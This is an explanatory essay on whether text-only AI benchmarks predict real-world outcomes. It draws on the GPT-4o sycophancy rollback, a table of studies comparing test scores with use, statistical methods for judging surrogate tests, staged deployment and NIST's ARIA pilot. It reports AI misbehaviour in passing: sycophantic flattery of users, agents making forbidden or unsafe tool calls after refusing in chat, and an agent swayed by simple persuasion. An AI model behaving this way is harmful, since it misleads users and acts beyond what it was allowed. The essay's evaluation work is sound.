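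Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts "generally looked good". The company then ran an A/B test, a live comparison in which a small number of users get the new version. Their ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and released it.

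The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

More realistic testing would not necessarily have prevented this. The A/B test involved real users with real problems, and its results still favoured the release. Sycophancy is visible in individual replies, so a text test for it might well have caught the problem, but OpenAI's release process didn't include one. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and will block a release over behaviour problems even when the results from live users look good.

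### Ratings and return visits as surrogates

A thumbs-up is a surrogate for having helped someone. It is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people click within seconds of reading a response, before they have acted on it by, for example, sending an angry email or leaving a job. A company that trains a model to earn more thumbs-ups also risks the surrogate paradox, in which ratings improve but results for users get worse.

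There is some experimental evidence that this happens. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied 1,364 American adults in four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks, with the model instructed to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The fourth group had no chatbot.

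The sycophantic version did best on every measure that a company would normally collect. After each session, people who used it felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful and felt better than people who used the other versions. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

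Over the three weeks, though, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others as before. The difference is small, and the researchers had classed the measure in advance as exploratory. Several of their main measures, including whether people felt understood by others, showed no clear effect. The researchers had also chosen dilemmas in which agreeing with the user was likely to be unwise. The result is therefore some evidence that ratings and wellbeing can move in opposite directions, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

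Return visits are even more ambiguous, because people come back to things they depend on as well as things that help them. Suppose two schools each give 100 pupils a different fractions tutor. With the first tutor, 70 pupils master fractions in a week and stop using it, and 30 come back. With the second, 30 master fractions and 70 come back. The second tutor is worse but has more than twice as many returning users. The British experiment suggests something similar could happen with companionship, since people who used the warm versions became more inclined to seek out AI companions even as their enjoyment declined.

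A company could make its live figures more informative by occasionally asking a random sample of users, some weeks later, what they did and how it turned out. Their answers would be imperfect, but they would at least describe the outcome.

### How long a study has to run

How long a study should last depends on the outcome it measures. A test without the chatbot can reveal poor learning on the same day, but checking whether pupils remember the material requires a test weeks or months later. Most studies are short. Chung and colleagues cite a review of ChatGPT in education in which 31 of the 44 studies of learning lasted eight weeks or less. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial of Google's LearnLM model in British classrooms, says that finding out whether the benefits last would ideally mean following students for several months and using external exams.

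Long studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted for the missing people, but this can't fully replace their answers. The study also didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so unhappiness may have led people to use one more.

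Models can change during a long trial. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a trial as long as the Taipei course would have spanned about two of them. Researchers can use a single version throughout, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, but the model in those early 2026 experiments dated from November 2024. Harrison and colleagues distinguish "evaluation lag", the wait for evidence, from "intervention drift", the changes to the product during that wait. They propose running small randomised trials repeatedly as the product changes and combining the results.

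This would work well for effects that appear within a few weeks, but it can't reveal slower ones, because ten four-week trials with different students don't show what forty weeks of use do to one student. If developers replace models faster than slow harms can appear, they may never learn which version caused a harm. Withdrawing the model doesn't necessarily undo the harm. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a school that discovers in June that its AI tutor has held pupils back can't give them the year again.

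Researchers can reduce the loss by testing features that outlast any one model, such as warmth or whether a tutor gives hints or answers. Kirk and colleagues also used written prompts and a model as grader to measure how relationship-seeking 100 models were. The typical model released in 2025 fell between their neutral and warmest versions. A developer could place a new model on the same scale in an afternoon and look up how four weeks of use at that level had affected people. The estimate would hold only if the new model had no other feature that changed the effect, such as a lifelike voice. The same assumption fails when doctors apply an old surrogate to a new class of drugs.

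## How often text-only results and real outcomes part

Nobody has measured how often text-only test results diverge from real outcomes across AI as a whole. That would require a complete list of tests and a real-world result to compare with each one. Several reviews cover dozens or hundreds of benchmarks, but they mostly describe what the tests contain or compare the tests with each other.

### Reviews of many benchmarks

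Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, starting from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers they kept gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. That evidence was sometimes just the developers' suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% (about 139) compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, so for most published benchmarks we don't know whether the results differ from real outcomes. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so some of the reported differences between models may be due to chance.

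Medicine has more data on real cases than most fields, but researchers seldom use it to test language models. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5% of the studies of language models in health care used real patient data.

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style benchmarks and 45% to 69% on those that imitate clinical practice. They conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness. That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it because both kinds of benchmark are tests, and neither measures effects on patients' health.

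The two ranges also come from different models, tasks and scoring methods. The lowest practice-style score, 45.8%, is o3-mini's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult cases from medical journals. Practising physicians average 20% on the same cases, so the low score mainly reflects how hard they are. The review's detailed table also gives exam scores below its headline range: 78.6% for GPT-4 on MedQA, and 69.2% for the best model on a Spanish licensing exam. The best practice-style score, 69.7%, is slightly higher than the Spanish exam score. Gong and colleagues say they have low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks. They also cite a closer comparison, still within a test, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% in conversations with patients.

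*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) compares seven models' scores on MedQA exam questions with their scores on hospital notes from health records. The researchers took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and matched each one to ten notes in which a doctor had settled on the same drug or diagnosis. The models scored 49% to 75% on the exam questions and 24% to 48% on the notes. Llama 3 had the second-lowest exam score and the highest score on the notes.

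Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of scores as modest, but their published figures give −0.06, which is close to zero. With only seven models, the true value could still be strongly positive or strongly negative. They also checked whether a correct exam answer predicted success on the matching notes. GPT-4 was right on 28% of notes overall and on 29% of those where it had answered the exam question correctly. Across all seven models, the average difference was about 9 percentage points. GPT-4 scored poorly partly because it often gave no answer to the real notes. The notes record what a doctor decided, so even this study doesn't show whether following a model's answer would have helped the patient.

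### Thirty-three comparisons

The table lists individual studies that compare a measure that is easier to collect with one closer to real use, for the same kind of work. The easier measure is usually a text test, but in some rows it is a set of stored images, a practice score or users' ratings. The table omits the simulated vending machine and the real businesses because the published results don't compare the same models in both.

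In the last column, "test" means both sides of the comparison are tests. "Simulated" means researchers rebuilt part of the setting, "people" means real people did tasks or had conversations set by researchers, and "in use" means real work, patients, classes or live traffic.

| Study | Cheaper measure | Nearer to use | Divergence | Overstated | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues, ImageNet | Original photographs | Scores 11% to 14% worse on new ones, same order | Level | Benefit | Test |
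| Wang, Baumann and colleagues, nine benchmarks | API scores | 3.4 points lower on chat websites, order often different | Level, ranking | Benefit | Test |
| Anthropic, harmful requests | 94.67% harmless without product instructions | 99.53% with them, two models swap places | Level, ranking | Danger | Simulated |
| Anthropic, self-harm | 99.3% appropriate on single messages | 60% in long conversations | Level | Safety | Simulated |
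| Lum and colleagues, bias | Least biased model on standard tests | Least biased in 2 of 9 realistic comparisons | Ranking | Unclear | Test |
| Williams and colleagues, misbehaviour | Simulated release | Direction right for 12 of 13 large changes | Predicted well | None | In use |
| Sheahan and Carroll, misbehaviour | Old public chats | Correlation of 0.65 with live rates | Level | Unclear | In use |
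| Sheahan and Carroll, model order | Artificial conversations | 53 of 55 pairs in the same order on real prompts | Predicted well | None | Test |
| Kutasov and colleagues, dilemmas | Better score after training on similar cases | Separate audits no better | Level | Safety | Simulated |
| Cartagena and Teixeira, tool calls | Written refusals | Up to 31% came with a forbidden call, despite safety instructions | Level | Safety | Simulated |
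| Gupta and colleagues, tool calls | Refusals in chat | Unsafe calls on 10% to 52% of the same requests, order different | Level, ranking | Safety | Simulated |
| Alaa and colleagues, doctors' notes | 49% to 75% on exam questions | 24% to 48% on notes, order unrelated | Level, ranking | Benefit | Test |
| Bean and colleagues, medical chatbots | Models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time | Users did so under 35% of the time, and exam topics didn't predict where | Level, ranking | Benefit | People |
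| Chang and colleagues, exam questions | GPT-4o 25 points ahead of Llama | 5 to 9 points ahead with users | Level | Benefit | People |
| Zhou and colleagues, customer service | Up to 77.8% success with simulated customers | 63.6% with people | Level | Benefit | People |
| Seshadri and colleagues, customer service | Simulated customers | 15 points off for US participants, in both directions | Level | Unclear | People |
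| Wang, Ho and Koyejo, user histories | Gemini's exam score without a history | Lower with one | Level | Benefit | Simulated |
| Kempermann and colleagues, advice | Safety of about 5 out of 7 | About 3 for the most vulnerable users | Level | Safety | Simulated |
| METR, code review | 58% passed automatic tests | About 34% acceptable after adjustment, order different | Level, ranking | Benefit | People |
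| METR, developers in early 2025 | About half of benchmark problems solved | Tasks took 19% longer | Level | Benefit | In use |
| Korom and colleagues, Nairobi | AI grader found 21.5% fewer treatment errors | Physicians found 12.7% fewer | Level | Benefit | In use |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Nairobi | About 92% of warnings mostly or fully appropriate | 19.5% followed in full, no clear change in treatment failure | Level | Benefit | In use |
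| Beede and colleagues, eye screening | Matched specialists on stored photographs | 21% of clinic photographs ungraded | Level | Benefit | In use |
| Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, eye screening | Matched specialists on stored photographs | Caught 91% of serious cases, specialists 85% | Predicted well | None | In use |
| Fenton and colleagues, mammograms | Software marked cancers that radiologists had missed | More false alarms, hardly any more cancers found | Reversal | Benefit | In use |
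| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | o3 outscored 94% of virologists | 5.2% of novices finished with AI, 6.6% without | Level | Danger | People |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, biology on a computer | Best model alone | Novices using models usually did worse | Level | Danger | People |
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Practice scores 48% better | Exam scores 17% worse | Reversal | Benefit | In use |
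| Luettgau and colleagues, personal advice | 0.09% of messages potentially harmful | No better off than people who discussed hobbies | Level | Benefit | People |
| Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots | 11 points more engaging at first | 4 points after twenty conversations | Level | Benefit | People |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Offline tests and live ratings looked good | OpenAI withdrew it within days | Reversal | Benefit | In use |
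| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy | Best ratings after each session | Slightly lower satisfaction with social life | Reversal | Benefit | People |
| Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions | More satisfied users | Users accepted more faulty replies | Reversal | Benefit | People |

Level gaps are the most common kind of divergence. They occur alone in 18 rows and with a ranking disagreement in six. One row has only a ranking disagreement, and five have sign reversals. In the other three, the earlier measure predicted the later result well.

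Buyers choosing between models mostly need to know how often the ranking changes between text-only results and real outcomes. Leaving aside the forecasts of misbehaviour rates, nine rows compare the ranking of two or more models. The ranking changed in six and stayed the same in three. Most of the other studies tested only one system or didn't compare rankings, so they couldn't have found a ranking disagreement.

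Only one of the five sign reversals, the GPT-4o update, involved text tests. The other four involved stored images, practice scores or users' ratings. A looser rule would also count two rows in which good benchmark scores had suggested that AI would help. In one, users of the medical chatbots named fewer relevant conditions than the control group. In the other, METR's developers took longer with AI. Sign reversals would still be a minority.

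Text-only results were too favourable in 24 rows, overstating benefit in 19 and safety in five. They overstated danger in only three, two of which concern biology, where the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success. Developers and researchers have also checked far fewer alarming scores than favourable ones, so the imbalance is weak evidence of which error is more common.

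Only ten of the 33 rows come from real use, and three of those ten still graded chatbot replies or clinical notes.

### Why no single rate can be quoted

Thirty of the 33 rows (91%) show some divergence, but that share is a poor estimate of how often text tests mislead, because surprising results are easier to publish. Suppose researchers check 100 tests and find that 20 are misleading. If they publish 16 of those 20 results but only 16 of the 80 reassuring ones, half of the published comparisons will show a misleading test, although the true rate is 20%. Nobody knows how strong this bias is for AI, because checks that find nothing unusual often go unreported.

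Researchers also choose which tests to check, and they have good reason to start with the ones they distrust. Lum and colleagues, for example, studied bias tests because those tests looked contrived. Medicine at least has lists of the surrogate endpoints in use, so reviewers can count how many have supporting evidence and how many nobody has examined.

AI has no comparable list of uses to draw a sample from. It is also unclear whether a coding assistant with millions of users should count the same as a chatbot in one clinic, or whether a test should count once or once for every model tested. Williams and colleagues' study fills one row but contains 60 pairs of forecast and result. If each pair had its own row, that study would outweigh all the others. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that hospitals should publish full lists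 of the AI products they use. Researchers could then check a random sample of products, at least in hospitals.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose an exact definition. Let E be the evidence that a benchmark records about a candidate, and D the correct decision about that candidate. The benchmark settles the decision if there is some rule φ such that

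D = φ(E)

for every candidate. In words, candidates with the same evidence must always call for the same decision. Suppose two health assistants both score 90% on the painkiller exam, but only one keeps patients off risky drugs. The clinic should accept one and refuse the other, and the score can't tell it which. A cleverer calculation from the same score can't help either, because it would give the same answer for both.

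Mansouri and Arai applied this definition to public data on chemicals, materials and images, not to language models in use. In Tox21, a toxicology dataset, the evidence was a compound's results on seven laboratory tests, and the decision depended on its result on an eighth. By their measure, 97.9% of the evidence was ambiguous, meaning that compounds with identical results on the seven tests needed different decisions. But a rule that picked the more common answer for each pattern of results was wrong for 1.19% of compounds.

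Both figures can be right, because a single exception in a group of a thousand identical compounds makes the whole group ambiguous. The low error rate is only weak evidence that the seven tests are useful, because most compounds had the same result on the eighth. The best rule based on the seven tests still made 85% as many errors as giving every compound the more common result. A reader could therefore truthfully say that this benchmark fails 98% of the time, fails 1% of the time, or adds very little. In JARVIS, a materials dataset where the evidence was a prediction of a different property, the same kind of rule was wrong for 20.3% of candidates.

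Any rate would also go out of date, as METR's first estimate for developers already has. A better model may close a gap by asking users better questions, or open a new one because people check its answers less.

### A register of forecasts checked after release

A public register could correct part of this. Before a release, the developer would record what its tests predict, which later measurement will check the prediction, how large an error counts as a miss, and when someone will do the check. The result would go in the register whether or not it was interesting. Researchers could then see both successful and failed forecasts, and would know the total number made.

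Williams and colleagues' study shows how such entries might look. Under their method, the developer reports after a release whether any important kind of misbehaviour was missing from the list, whether the known kinds rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and for GPT-5.4 their audit found none. They filed their final forecasts after the release, whereas a register would have required them beforehand.

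OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has started using the method alongside its other pre-release checks. One company's releases would fill a register of checked forecasts slowly. If 30% of forecasts miss, checking 20 would put the miss rate between about 10% and 50%. Checking 100 would shrink the margin to about 9 percentage points either way, but only if the forecasts were reasonably independent, and 20 forecasts about one model are not. Pooling entries from several companies would help and would allow separate miss rates for uses such as customer service and medical advice.

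Products that companies update often could supply many more entries. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system that tests customer-service agents in simulation. It runs 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and the candidates that pass go on to a live evaluation with customers. If the company recorded its prediction for each candidate, it could compare predictions with live results many times a year. The simulation uses stand-ins for tools that change records, so the live results would also show how often delays and faults in the real systems made the predictions wrong.

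However, screening leaves no live results for the candidates it rejects. If the simulation rejects 40 of 100 candidates, the register will show how many of the other 60 disappointed customers, but not how many of the 40 would have done well. A company could find out by giving a few rejected candidates to a small number of customers, if the likely mistakes were minor and easy to reverse. It could not do this with a model rejected for helping people make weapons, so forecasts of serious danger would remain the hardest to check.

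## Deciding when a text test is enough

A company can check its own tests without a public register if it has measured several past releases both on a text test and in use. It can treat each release as one trial, much as Buyse and colleagues compared drug trials, and see whether bigger gains on the test went with bigger gains in use.

### Six updates to a health assistant

Suppose the developer of the clinic's health assistant has released six updates. For each one, the developer ran the painkiller exam on the old and new versions. The clinic then gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its patients and measured how many more of them avoided risky drugs than in the other half. These invented results are in percentage points.

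| Update | Gain in exam score | Gain in patients who avoid risky drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 |

If x is the gain on the exam and y is the gain in use, the best-fitting straight line is

y = −1.09 + 0.60x

The correlation is 0.94, which looks excellent. Now a seventh update gains 4 points on the exam. The line predicts a gain of 1.3 points in use, but the clinic also needs to know how far off that prediction could be. A 95% prediction interval gives the range that should contain the next result 95% of the time:

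ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here ŷ is the prediction, n is the number of past updates (6), x̄ is their average exam gain (6.5), and s is the typical distance of the past results from the line (0.87). The multiplier t is 2.78, well above the usual 1.96, because there are only six updates. For a 4-point gain, the margin is 2.78 × 0.87 × 1.12, or 2.7 points. The interval runs from −1.4 to 4.0. The clinic should test the update in use because it could leave patients worse off.

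A 9-point exam gain predicts a 4.3-point gain in use, with an interval from 1.6 to 7.0, so the clinic could reasonably accept that update on the exam result alone. The interval excludes zero only for exam gains above about 6.1 points, a threshold called the surrogate threshold effect. More data would lower this threshold, but even with hundreds of past updates and the same scatter around the line, it would still be about 4.6 points, because updates with the same exam gain differ in their effects in use.

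In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) develops a fuller version of this method at Spotify. It sorts proposed changes into those to release, drop or A/B test, and limits the chance that a released change has no benefit or does harm. In an illustration with a customer-support agent, the limit is 10% and the squared correlation between true gains on the test and in use is 0.6. The rule releases changes that gain at least 2.94 points, drops those that lose at least 3.02, and sends the other 80% to an A/B test. Even a fairly good text test would therefore replace only about one A/B test in five.

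Past results are also noisy, which makes a good test look worse than it is. In the same illustration, the squared correlation would appear to be 0.24 until the team corrected for noise. A biased grader is harder to deal with. If a language model marks 90% of the old version's good answers as good but only 87% of the new version's, a true improvement of 2 percentage points can show up as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

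### What product teams have found

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The ratings and click rates were almost unrelated (squared correlation 0.02). The threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline needed a live test under the rule. This shows that the method can be used to identify a useless text test, but not that text tests usually fail, since clarity and clicks are different things.

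GitHub Copilot suggests edits while a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compares the offline scores of 20 candidate models at Microsoft with the results of full A/B tests. None of the reported correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One benchmark scored candidates on whether they made the suggestions developers should want. In both phases of the project, higher scores on this benchmark correlated with more dismissed suggestions (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.60) and only weakly with more accepted ones (0.25 and 0.05). The benchmark may mostly have measured how often a model made any suggestion.

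Each phase had only about ten candidates, so the true correlations could be much stronger or weaker. The comparison also excludes four A/B tests that the team stopped early, mostly because the candidates were clearly doing worse. Including them might have made the benchmarks look more or less predictive.

Some teams report closer links between text tests and real outcomes. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model's scores for proposed product strategies correlated at 0.67 with the strategies' A/B results. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) found that models with better offline relevance scores also got more clicks and purchases, though the link was weaker for one family of models. A team can't assume these results hold for its own product, but they suggest it is worth checking whether its text test predicts real outcomes.

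### Why conversations can't stand in for releases

Checking whether conversations with higher scores turn out better doesn't tell a developer whether a text test is enough, even though it usually has millions of conversations to check and few past releases. Suppose 600 patients ask the health assistant easy questions and 400 ask hard ones. The grader gives the easy conversations 9 out of 10, and 90% of those patients avoid risky drugs. It gives the hard conversations 5, and 40% of those patients avoid them. The average score is 7.4, and 70% of all patients avoid the drugs.

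An update then adds a warm opening and a neat summary to every reply. The grader gives each conversation one more point, which raises the average score to 8.4, but patients act exactly as before and the share who avoid risky drugs stays at 70%. Scores still correlate with outcomes across conversations as strongly as they did, but that correlation can't be used to tell whether the update helped. Schultzberg proves that scores can agree with outcomes across conversations without agreeing across updates, and the reverse. Doctors and drug regulators face the same distinction with surrogates.

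The fitted line also applies only to the kind of change that produced it. Schultzberg simulated one group of changes resembling prompt edits, with a squared correlation of 0.72, and another resembling model swaps, with a squared correlation of 0.02. Pooling them gave 0.27, which describes neither group. A rule fitted to the pooled data was meant to keep mistaken releases to 5%, but 10.6% of the model swaps released under it had no benefit or did harm.

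The clinic therefore can't rely on its line if the seventh update replaces the underlying model, or if the clinic starts offering the assistant to children. It would have to test the first few such changes in use and build a new record. Even for familiar changes, a team that releases on text scores alone stops learning how those releases turn out, so Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random sample of them.

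### Five questions

A hospital buying its first chatbot has no past releases to plot. It can still decide what evidence it needs by asking:

1. Is the text itself the outcome? If people want the text for its own sake, a test on realistic requests can measure the outcome directly.
2. How many links separate the text from the outcome? The hospital should list the links that the test leaves out, such as whether patients understand the reply, and look for separate evidence on each.
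3. Has anyone checked the test for this use? *PROXIMA* (2026) counts a stand-in measure as reliable only if its effects track long-term effects across experiments, it usually leads to the same decision, and both hold for different groups of users. An unchecked test can still help to reject weak candidates.
4. Did the developer train the model towards the test? If it did, or if nobody outside the company knows, the hospital needs fresh questions that the developer hasn't seen.
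5. How bad is an error, and can anyone undo it? If errors are minor and easy to reverse, a small release may be the cheapest way to find out. If they are severe or permanent, evidence from people or working systems has to come first.

The answers work together. A long chain of untested links may be acceptable for a film recommender but not for a medicine reminder.

### Translation, refusals, health advice and payments

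A firm that translates kettle manuals can rely mostly on a text test, because the text is what it sells. It should test on its own manuals and have bilingual reviewers check a sample, since an automatic score may miss a wrong technical term. A reviewer can usually correct a mistake before the manual is printed. For a Spanish medicine leaflet, the outcome is the dose people take, so the firm should also ask some Spanish speakers how many tablets they would take. If the English word "once" is left in the translation, a patient might take eleven tablets, because *once* is Spanish for eleven.

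Whether a text test of refusals is enough depends on whether the model has tools. If a chatbot has none, the developer wants to prevent the dangerous text itself, so a text test can check for it directly. The test should include the product's own system prompt, because a system prompt was enough to reverse the ranking of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests. It should also include long conversations and fresh prompts, because developers train models to refuse. The test doesn't measure how much a novice could do with an answer; that requires an uplift study. If the model has tools, testing written refusals is not enough. Qwen3-14B made an unsafe tool call on about half of the requests it had refused in chat.

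A text test isn't enough to approve a health chatbot. Users have to supply the right facts, understand the reply and act on it. Exam scores didn't predict where Bean and colleagues' participants would succeed, developers may well have trained their models on similar questions, and a missed emergency can kill someone. The clinic can use a text test to reject a model that approves ibuprofen for the woman who takes blood pressure tablets, since a model that fails when given all the facts is unlikely to do better without them. A model that passes still needs a trial with people, and then a trial that measures patients' health.

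When testing an agent that can make payments, the evaluator should check the account rather than the agent's reply. The developer can start with a copy of the payment system and fake money, and have testers impersonate suppliers and managers, since fairly simple persuasion worked on Anthropic's shopkeeper. Limits on the agent's powers also change how much evidence is needed. If it can make at most 200 payments a day of up to £50 each, the most it can lose in a day is £10,000. A firm that can afford that loss might move to a small live test quite soon, with a person approving any larger payment. Without a cap, a single transfer to a fraudster could be ruinous and impossible to recover.

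### Writing down what a benchmark assumes

To answer these questions, a buyer needs to know how a benchmark works, which its developers often leave unclear. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short form called a BenchmarkCard. The developers fill it in once, with facts such as who wrote the examples, whether each contains all the necessary information, and whether the model answers in a single turn. They also state whether the test treats the model's answer as the final decision, and what outcome it measures. A buyer then notes beside each entry whether the same is true in the intended use.

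Their example is the test of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues. The card would record that doctors wrote complete scenarios, the model answered each in a single reply, and its answer counted as the decision. A hospital planning to offer the chatbot to patients would write "no" or "partially" beside each of these.

Raman and colleagues also estimate how much each difference contributed to the 61-point gap between how often the models alone and their users named a relevant condition. The models lost 12 points when they read single messages written by participants instead of the doctors' scenarios, and another 19 when the conversation ran over several turns. A better benchmark could imitate both the participants' messages and the longer conversations. The other 30 points came from what people did with the answers. This split is rough, since it depends partly on the order in which researchers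 remove the differences, and Bean and colleagues' own figures put the loss in conversation at about 26 points rather than 31.

Even so, it supports a sensible order of work. Raman and colleagues suggest collecting a small sample of real conversations and fixing the problems they reveal before paying for studies of people's decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards lead to better choices. A card also depends on honest, informed answers from the benchmark's designers.

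### From replayed conversations to live monitoring

A developer can move towards real use in stages. The table starts with the least realistic method.

| Method | What it finds | Cost | Main risk or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations | Bad replies to real requests | Low for a company with logs | Privacy, and users can't react to the new reply |
| Simulated users | Failures over several turns or with tools | Low | Simulated people are too easy to please |
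| Silent running beside staff | Faults in live data, slow replies, disagreements with staff | Moderate | Nobody acts on the output, so its effect stays unknown |
| Supervised human trial | What people ask, understand and decide | High | Volunteers may not behave like real users |
| Staged release | Problems of scale, misuse and unexpected requests | Low per user | Real people bear the harm |
| Randomised roll-out | The average effect on a chosen outcome | High if the outcome is slow or rare | The team may choose the wrong outcome |
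| Monitoring | New faults, new uses and gradual changes | Continuing | The harm has already happened |

Replaying conversations, as OpenAI does in deployment simulation, is a good start for a company that has recent logs and its users' permission. Simulated users allow longer exchanges, but they don't behave or rate agents enough like real people. Zhou and colleagues scored 31 simulators on a 100-point scale for how closely their behaviour and ratings matched people's. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When the agent made a mistake, simulated customers tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users matched speakers of Indian English especially poorly. Developers can use simulated users to find bugs and discard bad candidates, but shouldn't use their ratings to predict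 how satisfied real users will be.

In silent running, the system receives live cases but nobody sees its output. This can expose faults that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted whether infants had a blocked kidney. On stored data, it ranked a blocked case above an unblocked one 90% of the time. In silent running, that fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the figure rose to between 85% and 91% on two further sets of live cases.

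Silent running suits a tool that makes one prediction per patient better than it suits a chatbot. If a nurse answers a patient's message while the chatbot drafts its own reply unseen, the patient responds only to the nurse. The clinic can compare the two replies but can't see how the conversation with the chatbot would have continued. It also can't learn whether staff would follow good advice, which mattered a lot in Nairobi.

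Researchers can answer that with a supervised trial, because they watch participants use the system and can step in. A staged release goes further by giving the system to a small share of real users. With 500 million weekly users, even a 1% release of GPT-4o would have reached 5 million people. A staged release also helps only if someone measures the right thing, since the results of OpenAI's A/B test supported releasing the sycophantic version.

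Randomised roll-outs have a less obvious weakness, because people change what they ask when a model changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example with two email assistants. Both write usable drafts for 90% of routine requests, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on only 30%. The new assistant's first drafts are so good that most of its users ask for something difficult next, while most users of the old one keep asking for routine emails. In the second round, the new assistant succeeds 72% of the time and the old one 83%. A company that compared only these overall rates would keep the worse assistant. Comparing success rates separately for each kind of request would avoid this mistake.

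*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same automatic checks before and after release, so that a team can see when live results drift from its test results. Tests before release mostly catch failures that somebody has already thought of, and monitoring after release can find the others.

Few teams need all seven methods, but medicine uses a similar order. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, proposes testing a model on old records, then on records from other places and times, and then silently. It then recommends a small study with clinicians, a randomised trial and continued surveillance. This caution seems justified, given what happened when doctors trusted a surrogate for this type of drug.

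### NIST's ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining several kinds of test in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. These had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. Each task had three kinds of test: fixed prompts, "red teaming" by people who tried to make the application break its rules, and field testing by people who used it normally.

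Trained annotators rated the resulting conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the ratings and questionnaire answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) published three examples.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
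| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because their tasks differ, but within each application the kind of test made a large difference. The travel planner and the television guide looked safer when tested with fixed prompts than when people used them, while the meal planner looked much riskier. The annotators' ratings alone show the same pattern, so the testers' opinions don't explain it. The meal planner had only eight fixed prompts, and several were tricky, including requests for a barbecue menu that suits someone with a nut allergy and for meat that is "the more raw, the better". A few well-chosen prompts can evidently reveal problems that ordinary users seldom run into, but eight can't show how often those problems occur.

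ARIA's field testing is closer to a supervised trial than to real use. Testers imagined that they wanted to plan a meal, then rated how likely they were to cook it. Nobody checked whether they cooked it or whether anyone had an allergic reaction. The pilot tested how people talk to an application, but not what happens afterwards.

ARIA is not a certification scheme, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so a good score doesn't mean a product is approved for use. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a new NIST service that tests models on hidden data, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own goals.

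### Consent, harm, delay and noise

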